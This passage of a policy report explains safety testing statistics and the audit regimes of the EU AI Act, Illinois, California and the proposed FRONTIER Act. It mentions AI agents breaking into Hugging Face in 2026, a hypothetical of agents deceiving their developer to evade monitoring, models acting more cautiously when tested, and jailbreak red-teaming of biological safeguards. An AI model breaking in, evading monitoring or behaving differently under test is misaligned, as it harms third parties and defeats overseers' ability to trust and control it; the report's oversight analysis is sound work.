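With no successes among the 300 novices, the upper bound on the success rate at 95 percent confidence is 3/300, or 1 percent, so the result supports a claim of "below 1 percent" and nothing stronger. A claim of "below 0.1 percent" would need 3,000 trials without a success. If one of the 300 novices had succeeded, the bound would have risen to about 1.6 percent and the provider would have missed its limit.

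Even a 1 percent failure rate could be too high for a danger this serious. Someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The assessor can report that the provider met its own limit, but judging whether that limit is strict enough requires an adequacy assessment.

The calculation also holds only for attempts like those tested, because it treats the 300 trials as a random sample of the attempts that the claim covers. A real attacker may have months instead of an hour, some laboratory training, or a jailbreak published after the tests. The trials must be independent. If ten people had each made 30 nearly identical attempts, the assessor would have little more than ten separate pieces of evidence, and the bound for ten clean trials is 26 percent. If the specialists who grade the answers overlook a fifth of the dangerous ones, the bound for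 300 trials rises to 1.25 percent.

Another problem is that the model may detect that it is being tested and behave more cautiously than usual. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a method for limiting safety claims to what the tests can support. It also warns that if the developer alone defines the conditions of real use, the audit may approve whatever the developer already wanted to claim.

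The assessor should therefore also hire experts to spend several weeks trying to defeat the safeguards. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to these attempts, because the experts choose the most promising attacks and learn from each failure. Any successful attack reveals a fault for the provider to correct. Even if every attack fails, a more skilled attacker might still succeed, as Brundage and colleagues note of simulated attacks on computer networks.

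If the experts also fail, the assessor could defensibly report that 300 untrained adults each spent an hour trying to get dangerous biological help from a named version of the model, with its filters on, and none succeeded. The assessor can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of such attempts would succeed, and can report the experts' work separately. The assessor should state that the verdict does not cover trained attackers, longer efforts or later jailbreaks, and the provider should stop citing it after materially changing the model or the filters.

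## What does EU law require of general-purpose models?

The EU's AI Act requires conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, but not for the general-purpose models that many of these systems run on, so model providers don't need a certificate from a notified body. They must all document their models, and those with the most powerful models must also test them and reduce their risks.

### Conformity assessment for high-risk systems

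The act treats a model as a component of a system, which is the application that people use, such as a program that ranks job applicants. An annex lists uses that can make a system high-risk, including biometric identification, education, hiring, credit scoring and policing. An AI safety component is also high-risk if it belongs to a product that already needs third-party assessment, as with software that shuts off the gas when a cooker's flame goes out.

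For hiring and most other uses on the list, providers assess their own systems under a procedure called internal control (Annex VI). The provider checks its quality management against the act, then examines its technical documentation to see whether the system meets the requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. It also confirms that its design process and plan for monitoring the system match the documentation. Finally, it signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

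Under the act's text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a provider of a biometric system must go to an outside assessor, called a notified body, if official technical standards don't exist or if it hasn't applied them in full. The notified body then examines the provider's quality management and documentation (Annex VII). A provider that has fully applied the standards can choose to assess itself instead, which the act calls internal control. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

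An AI component in a regulated product goes through that product's existing procedure, so the notified body that examines a cooker would also examine its software. Notified bodies can apply for designation to assess systems built on general-purpose models, such as a medical device that contains a language model. A certificate from that assessment would cover the device but not the model in general.

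These duties were to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set the current dates.

| What the company sells | Who assesses it before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education or credit system | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
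| Biometric system | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied official standards | December 2, 2027 |
| AI safety component in a cooker or medical device | Whoever the product's own rules require, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |
| General-purpose model | Nobody has to certify it, but the provider must document it | August 2, 2025, or August 2, 2027 for models already on the market in August 2025 |
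| General-purpose model with systemic risk | The provider, with outside evaluators if it follows the code of practice | The same dates as other general-purpose models |

High-risk systems put on the market before the rules start to apply to them are exempt until the provider significantly changes their design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A company therefore has a reason to launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and then change its design as little as possible.

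### How general-purpose models got their own rules

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 classified systems by their intended purpose, so it barely covered models with many possible uses, such as writing poems or screening job applicants. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, lawmakers could no longer treat such models as a minor issue. The Council's draft relied on self-assessment.

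The European Parliament adopted its position on June 14, 2023, which added Article 28b on foundation models. Before putting a model on the market, a provider would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks and evaluate the model "with the involvement of independent experts". It would also have had to register the model and give downstream companies enough documentation to comply with the law themselves. Parliament did not require the certificate from a notified body that the Future of Life Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted.

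In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for the models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper. Developers would have published model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits, and would at first have faced no penalties for breaking the code. The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. France and Germany also had national developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had both lobbied against strict rules.

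The governments' argument was weak because a small company building on a model often cannot inspect or repair it. Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties, and the deal reached on December 8 included them, with stricter ones for models that pose systemic risk. The deal left most of the detail to a code of practice and required no outside certification.

### The duties in the act

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

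A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the act's threshold for systemic risk, 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, or after the provider learns that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that run it. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the harms that the Commission says these providers must address, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

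The act requires providers to document their "internal and/or external adversarial testing", but outsiders need not do any of it. A provider could therefore argue that its own staff's tests are enough, although the code of practice is stricter.

### Outside evaluators under the code of practice

Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. According to The Decoder, the first draft called for bodies such as the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models) and suitable third parties to carry out sufficient independent expert testing before deployment. The final safety chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) keeps the principle but adds two exceptions.

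Companies that sign the chapter agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk before release, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially or operationally, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. The code does not specify how much of an evaluator's income can come from one developer before the evaluator counts as dependent.

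The company must give evaluators adequate time and access, including access to the model version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but some outside testers were getting only days at the end of 2025.

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Suppose a provider releases a smaller, cheaper version of its main model. It can skip outside testing for hacking risk if three conditions hold:

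- It does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

A model that is clearly better at hacking than its predecessors won't qualify for the exception, which should therefore matter least for the most capable new models. However, any model released before the code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, even if no outsider has tested it. A model that qualifies for the exception can also become the reference for the next one, once the provider has completed the rest of its risk assessment and reported to the AI Office. Several minor increases could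 then add up to a large one, although the code requires a safety margin for uncertainty.

The second exception applies when a provider has searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. The provider must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the code does not require it to delay the release until an evaluator is available.

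The provider decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, even when outside evaluators test it. It sets and applies its own criteria, then explains to the AI Office in a "Model Report" how the evaluators' findings influenced its decision. It normally submits this report by the day of release, and the AI Office does not have to approve the model first. At least once a year, the provider also reviews whether its safety framework is adequate and whether it has followed it. An adequacy assessment and a compliance audit would cover the same two questions, but the provider can do this review itself.

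After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's rules, and it can normally delay their publications by at most 30 business days. This access lets outsiders look for faults that the first tests missed.

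### What signing the code changes

Signing the code does not give a company the presumption of conformity that a cooker manufacturer gets by following an official standard. The July 2026 regulation states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", and the code says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. An official European standard for general-purpose models could create the presumption. Some accounts exaggerate the legal effect of signing, including an article on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, which states that adherence should give companies a "presumption of compliance".

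A provider that signs the code of practice can use its adherence to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission must take commitments made under the code into account when it sets a fine. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means.

By September 2026 the European Commission's list of signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta had refused, complaining that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. No large Chinese developer was on the list. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek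 among those that had not signed by January.

These companies must still obey the act if they offer models in the EU. But the commitment to use external evaluators comes from the code, so Meta could try to show that its internal tests satisfy the law. The AI Office would then have to decide whether they do.

### The AI Office's powers and their first use

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce model providers' duties. If it doubts a company's claim that its safeguards stop novices from getting help with biological weapons, for example, it can first demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the act's scientific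 panel of independent experts.

If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict sales of the model or have the company withdraw or recall it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

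This gives the EU a form of outside assessment in which the regulator, not the company, chooses the assessor. But the power is for investigating particular cases, so a model can reach the market without being examined in this way. The AI Office also prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

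The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports over 30 recipients. On September 11, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

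In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests covering security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. The requests concerned break-ins by the companies' models that summer. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or ordered a recall.

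Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. It generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and one of OpenAI's models was a research model it never meant to sell. Under the act, however, providers should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, and the code explicitly includes development before release. The Commission's case is probably stronger for models that were already on sale. If that case fails for purely internal models, the EU's rules won't cover some of the harms for which outside assessment seemed most useful.

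*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, but this works only if the company notices the breach and accepts that the rule applies.

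The AI Office also has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With its present staff, the office could probably examine a few models closely each year, but not every important release.

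### A hiring tool built on someone else's model

Suppose a company in Lyon with 40 employees builds a tool that ranks job applications and sells it to employers. The tool uses an American provider's model through an API. From December 2, 2027, the Lyon company will be the provider of a high-risk system and will have to carry out the internal-control assessment itself.

The company might run 2,000 applications through the tool twice, changing only the applicants' names, to see whether the tool ranks women or people with Arabic names lower. The company must also keep records of the tool's operation and design it so that a recruiter can understand and override a ranking. It then signs the declaration of conformity, and no notified body has to examine the tool or the model it is built on.

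The American provider assesses any systemic risks its model has, but not specifically its fairness in French hiring. It must already give the Lyon company documentation on the model's abilities and limits, its acceptable uses, the technical means of integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. The provider can protect its trade secrets, so the Lyon company may learn that the training data included public websites, but not which ones.

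From December 2027, the two companies must also have a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help that the Lyon company needs to comply with the act. The 2026 regulation added fines for breaking this rule. The agreement should require advance notice of model updates, because an update could change the rankings and make the Lyon company's tests outdated.

The rule is harder to apply if the Lyon company downloads an open-weight model. The act exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools from the written agreement, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A developer that has never heard of the Lyon company would apparently still need a written agreement with it, and the act doesn't explain how the two would make one.

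If the company instead turned an ordinary office chatbot into a hiring tool, it would take over as provider of that system. The chatbot's original provider would have to supply documentation, describe known failures and allow targeted testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system, so the Lyon company should read the terms of use before it starts building.

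French authorities would supervise the Lyon company's tool. If the American provider built a hiring tool on its own model and sold it, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool. The provider would still do its own assessment of the tool before selling it.

### No duty to check customers

No EU rule requires model providers to verify who their customers are. The proposed KYC paragraph never became law. The code of practice mentions "vetted users" only once, where it lists limiting API access to them as a possible safety measure. A signatory can choose other measures if they make the risk acceptable. EU sanctions bind model providers as they do other companies, but do not set out a procedure for checking customers.

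The code's monitoring rules come closer to KYC. They require signatories to gather information about a model after release, which a provider could do well without knowing any customer's legal name. The suggested methods include privacy-preserving logs and records of customers who break the terms of use.

Since December 2, 2026 the EU has also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if the system is meant for this or lacks reasonable safeguards against it. The regulation's introduction suggests filters, usage restrictions and ways to detect abuse. A system intended to make intimate images of real people should also have a reliable way to collect the consent of the person shown. This protects a teenager whose photograph a classmate uploads, but it does not verify the uploader's identity.

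The AI Office could still prompt a particular provider to check its customers. If an evaluation found that a model gave attackers dangerous help with hacking, the Commission could require the provider to reduce that risk, and the provider might do so by limiting the capability to vetted customers.

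## Which outside audits do American laws and bills require?

Illinois is the only American state that requires AI developers to hire an outside auditor, and the requirement starts in 2028. California has passed rules for auditors but does not require any developer to use one. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require yearly audits nationwide and a more demanding assessment of the largest developers.

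### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, covers "frontier models". These are foundation models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The act requires an audit only of a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

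From January 1, 2028, these companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company handles ten matters, such as the thresholds at which it considers an ability dangerous, the security of its unreleased weights and the risks of using its models internally.

All of this concerns "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

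- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Information that people can easily find elsewhere does not count. The definition also leaves out most of the harms that customers cause. A network that uses a chatbot to swindle thousands of people out of small sums causes many separate losses, and humans are in charge throughout. The harm caused by a teenager who makes a fake nude image of a classmate is far below the threshold.

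Every year, the company must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the section of the act that requires the framework. The auditor therefore checks whether the framework covers the ten matters, whether the company did what it promised, and whether it published the required report with each new model. The audit does not have to cover the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

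Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a shift from trusting developers' own documents to verifying them. The act still requires only a compliance audit. If a company's framework allows it to release a model whose biology filter fails in up to 5 percent of tests, the auditor can check that staff ran the tests and that the failure rate was within that limit, but the act does not require the auditor to judge whether 5 percent is too high.

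The company chooses and pays the auditor, which could compromise the auditor's independence. The act bars either party from having a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", though hardly any exist for frontier AI. It must also have experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. No public body licenses the auditors or approves the company's choice.

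Auditors are entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can make them read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The act does not expressly mention interviews or access to live systems. An auditor could use dated documents to show that the head of safety approved a release two days late, but might have to negotiate to see whether the company's monitoring detects a misbehaving agent.

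In a signed report, the auditor must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess internal controls and describe the methods used. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. These officials can also ask to see the report, but the company may keep its redactions, so the state may never read those passages. The company must describe and justify the redactions, and keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus five years.

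The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to hire an auditor and failing to follow the company's own framework. A bad report could give the attorney general evidence of a violation, though it is not a violation in itself. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005 percent of that revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent. Such a company will probably worry more about customers and investors reading the report than about the fine.

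### California's voluntary system

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million but does not require an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. The law also creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents, protects whistleblowers and sets civil penalties (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). The state reviews the law every year and can recommend changes, but it relies largely on developers and whistleblowers to learn whether a company keeps its promises.

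On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about the people who might check those promises. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 covers independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that the state designates. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how an auditor can gain or lose IVO status.

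The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, methods and conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the verdict. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to develop the criteria. Each IVO will report yearly on its methods and on any changes to its funding that affect its independence.

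SB 813 states that it does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, though the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. A company might still want an audit in case someone sues over harm from its model. An audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant to such a case but does not decide it. The developer could therefore show a jury a good audit report, though a victim's lawyer could also use a bad one.

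A California State Assembly committee analysis from July 2026 describes an earlier version of the bill, under which a new commission would have written two sets of standards, one for compliance with California law and a stricter one for systems that substantially exceeded its requirements. The second set would have given IVOs something close to a published measure of adequacy. Under the final law, each IVO proposes its own benchmarks when it applies, so a customer comparing two verdicts will first have to find out whether the two IVOs tested for the same things.

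### New York, Virginia and the ASSURE Act

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, does not require an audit either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the laws of California, New York and Illinois follow the same core template, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that only Illinois, of the three, requires an audit. Virginia has enacted only a law calling for a study.

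California may soon go further than Illinois. On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would place evaluators chosen by the state inside large developers. The requirement would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Frontier developers would also have to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally and before releasing it. California's Office of Emergency Services could issue orders to contain a critical safety incident.

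A company that disliked its evaluator could not hire a more agreeable one. The evaluators would also be on site if agents began to misbehave between yearly audits, as OpenAI's agents did in May 2026. But the state would need to find enough qualified people, whom AI companies also want to hire.

Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, met SB 53's threshold for a report to the government. An incident can fall short under the wording in Illinois, for example, because losing control of a model is reportable there only if it causes death or bodily injury. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so the attack would count only under another part of the definition, for example if the agents had deceived OpenAI to evade its monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. AB 1 would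 expand the definition of a reportable incident to cover the recent cases and require a report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses the bill if its technical faults are fixed, and thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out its frontier law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Illinois has already copied much of SB 53, so other states could also copy a California law with state-appointed evaluators, unless Congress prevents it.

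### Two kinds of assessment in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan and Scott Franklin among its five original cosponsors. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that they drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three groups.

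| Group | Threshold | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | None |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Yearly compliance audit, plus continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO |

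The yearly compliance audit closely follows the Illinois text, including its rules on fees and financial interests, but it would be stronger in three respects. Auditors would have a right to timely access to staff and systems as well as documents. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not pass by following a framework with no substance. Each day of a violation would also count separately, so a developer that went 100 days without the required audit could owe $100 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

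The federal bill uses the same figures for catastrophic risk as Illinois, 50 people or $1 billion, but adds help with cyber weapons to the definition. It also replaces "expert-level" help with help that is "not publicly available". A model that gave someone planning a poisoning an unpublished but fairly simple shortcut might therefore meet the federal definition but not the Illinois one.

For very large developers, an IVO would judge whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were good enough. It would explicitly assess models that a company used only internally, which matters because the model at the centre of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for sale. The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

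Suppose an IVO sends a critical report to the company and the Under Secretary on June 1. Both receive it at the same time, so the company cannot first persuade the IVO to soften it. The company has until June 15 to tell the IVO in writing what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By July 1, the company must send the opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the original report. If the IVO later learns that its favourable verdict no longer holds, perhaps because a model has gained a new ability, it must send a supplemental report within seven days.

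### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The IVO assesses whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

In the simplest reading, the IVO multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value, and the developer passes if the expected benefits exceed the expected loss. Suppose that a model will bring $50 billion in benefits, and that there is a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $2 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the developer passes, though most people would probably not call that risk acceptable.

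The calculation also shows a gap in the definition. Suppose that spending $100 million on better safeguards would halve the probability and so reduce the expected loss by $10 billion. The safeguards are clearly worth buying, but the company has already passed without them. A better test would also require the developer to have taken every precaution that cost much less than the harm it prevented.

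The people who benefit can also differ from those who bear the risk. The provider and its customers may receive most of the $50 billion, while the victims of a released pathogen could be people who have never used the model. The bill does not specify whether an IVO should count a company's profits as a benefit, how it should value a death, or how cautious it should be when a probability is little more than a guess. The Under Secretary's rules on assessments might answer some of these questions.

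The probability is the hardest number to estimate. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If one IVO puts the probability of the same catastrophe at 1 percent and another puts it at 3 percent, the expected loss is $20 billion by the first estimate and $60 billion by the second. The developer, which chooses its IVO, would pass with the first and fail with the second.

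### What happens after a bad verdict

The bill's fines apply if a developer fails to hire an IVO, withholds access, misses a report or misrepresents the facts. If an IVO finds a model's safeguards inadequate, the bill does not automatically take the model off the market. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory, and these would largely determine the consequences of such a finding.

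If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the developer can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify it. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

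These orders would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause seems intended to prevent improvised shutdowns, but it might not have stopped the one in June 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based his letter to Anthropic on the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain its models, and a later secretary could argue that this is a different ground from imminent catastrophic risk.

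The bill is also strict about the IVOs themselves. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests, methods and staff. The Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence on any of these findings:

- its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work;
- a material change compromises its independence;
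- models it verified turn out not to have acceptable safeguards;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has broken its duties under the act.

An IVO can defend itself against the fourth finding by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out. This defense gives IVOs a strong reason to document weaknesses in writing, but also some reason to list every conceivable one, which would make their reports less useful.

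Losing its licence is the main penalty an IVO would face, because the bill protects it from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused it. Carelessness alone would not make the IVO liable. Without this protection, a small non-profit could hardly risk assessing a model that might cause billions of dollars in damage.

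### When the federal duties would start

Suppose Congress passed the bill on March 1, 2027. The rules for licensing IVOs would be due by August 28. If the first IVO able to do the work received its licence on January 1, 2028, existing very large developers would have until January 1, 2029 to hire one. If no suitable organisation ever applied for a licence, the duty to hire one would never begin. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether there are enough IVOs and whether they are independent.

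The thresholds could also weaken over time. The Under Secretary could raise the 10<sup>26</sup> figure by regulation but could not lower it, even though better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. A developer would have to apply its framework only to models above the threshold, even if one of its models below the threshold was better at hacking.

### The effect on state laws

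The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the ban. The Act would almost certainly also preempt AB 1's provisions for state-appointed evaluators. It might not preempt SB 813, since that bill imposes no duty on developers.

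States could still protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI, set conditions for their own purchases and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue developers for breaking the federal law, so a state that lost its own audit rules could still help enforce the federal ones.

The bill's clause on state laws has no delay, so it would presumably apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework and arrange their first audit. If the bill passed in March 2027, California might have to stop enforcing SB 53's framework duty months before the federal replacement began. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one started.

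Illinois's act would smooth a transition to federal rules by letting the state designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter duties, including audits. A developer that declares it will follow that law counts as complying with the Illinois act. If the developer then breaks the federal law, it also violates the Illinois act.

The bill, H.R. 9925, had not reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena, and it will lapse on January 3 unless both chambers pass it first. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act is still a discussion draft that nobody has formally introduced. For three years, it would block state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

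### Supporters and opponents

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to protect Americans from catastrophe while giving developers clear rules. Franklin says the tiers limit the strictest duties to a handful of companies. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive has endorsed the plan for outside reviews. OpenAI's support carries some weight because the company would face the bill's heaviest duties, but it would also gain a single national set of rules in place of several state ones.

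CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* lists Anthropic among those whose requests and recommendations led to amendments in May, before the bill became law. It also lists the state's emergency agency, the campaign group Secure AI and Senate Republicans. The amendments clarified who could carry out an audit and what it should include, added protections for proprietary information and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. CNHI does not specify which of these changes Anthropic sought.

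Before those changes, a critic complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. The final act requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, but it lets the company decide who is competent. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, still objected afterwards that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. This objection applies more strongly to an adequacy assessment than to the Illinois audit, which mainly checks whether a company did what it had written down. But TechNet is right that standards are missing, and if a company's framework is vague, even a compliance auditor will have to guess what the company promised.

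Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes any state law that regulates AI developers. In its *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, opposed even a registry of auditors.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, as the bill's source. Fathom's model is attractive mainly because a private verifier can replace an outdated test without waiting for a legislature to change the law. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also gave a political reason, saying in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was leading because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks.

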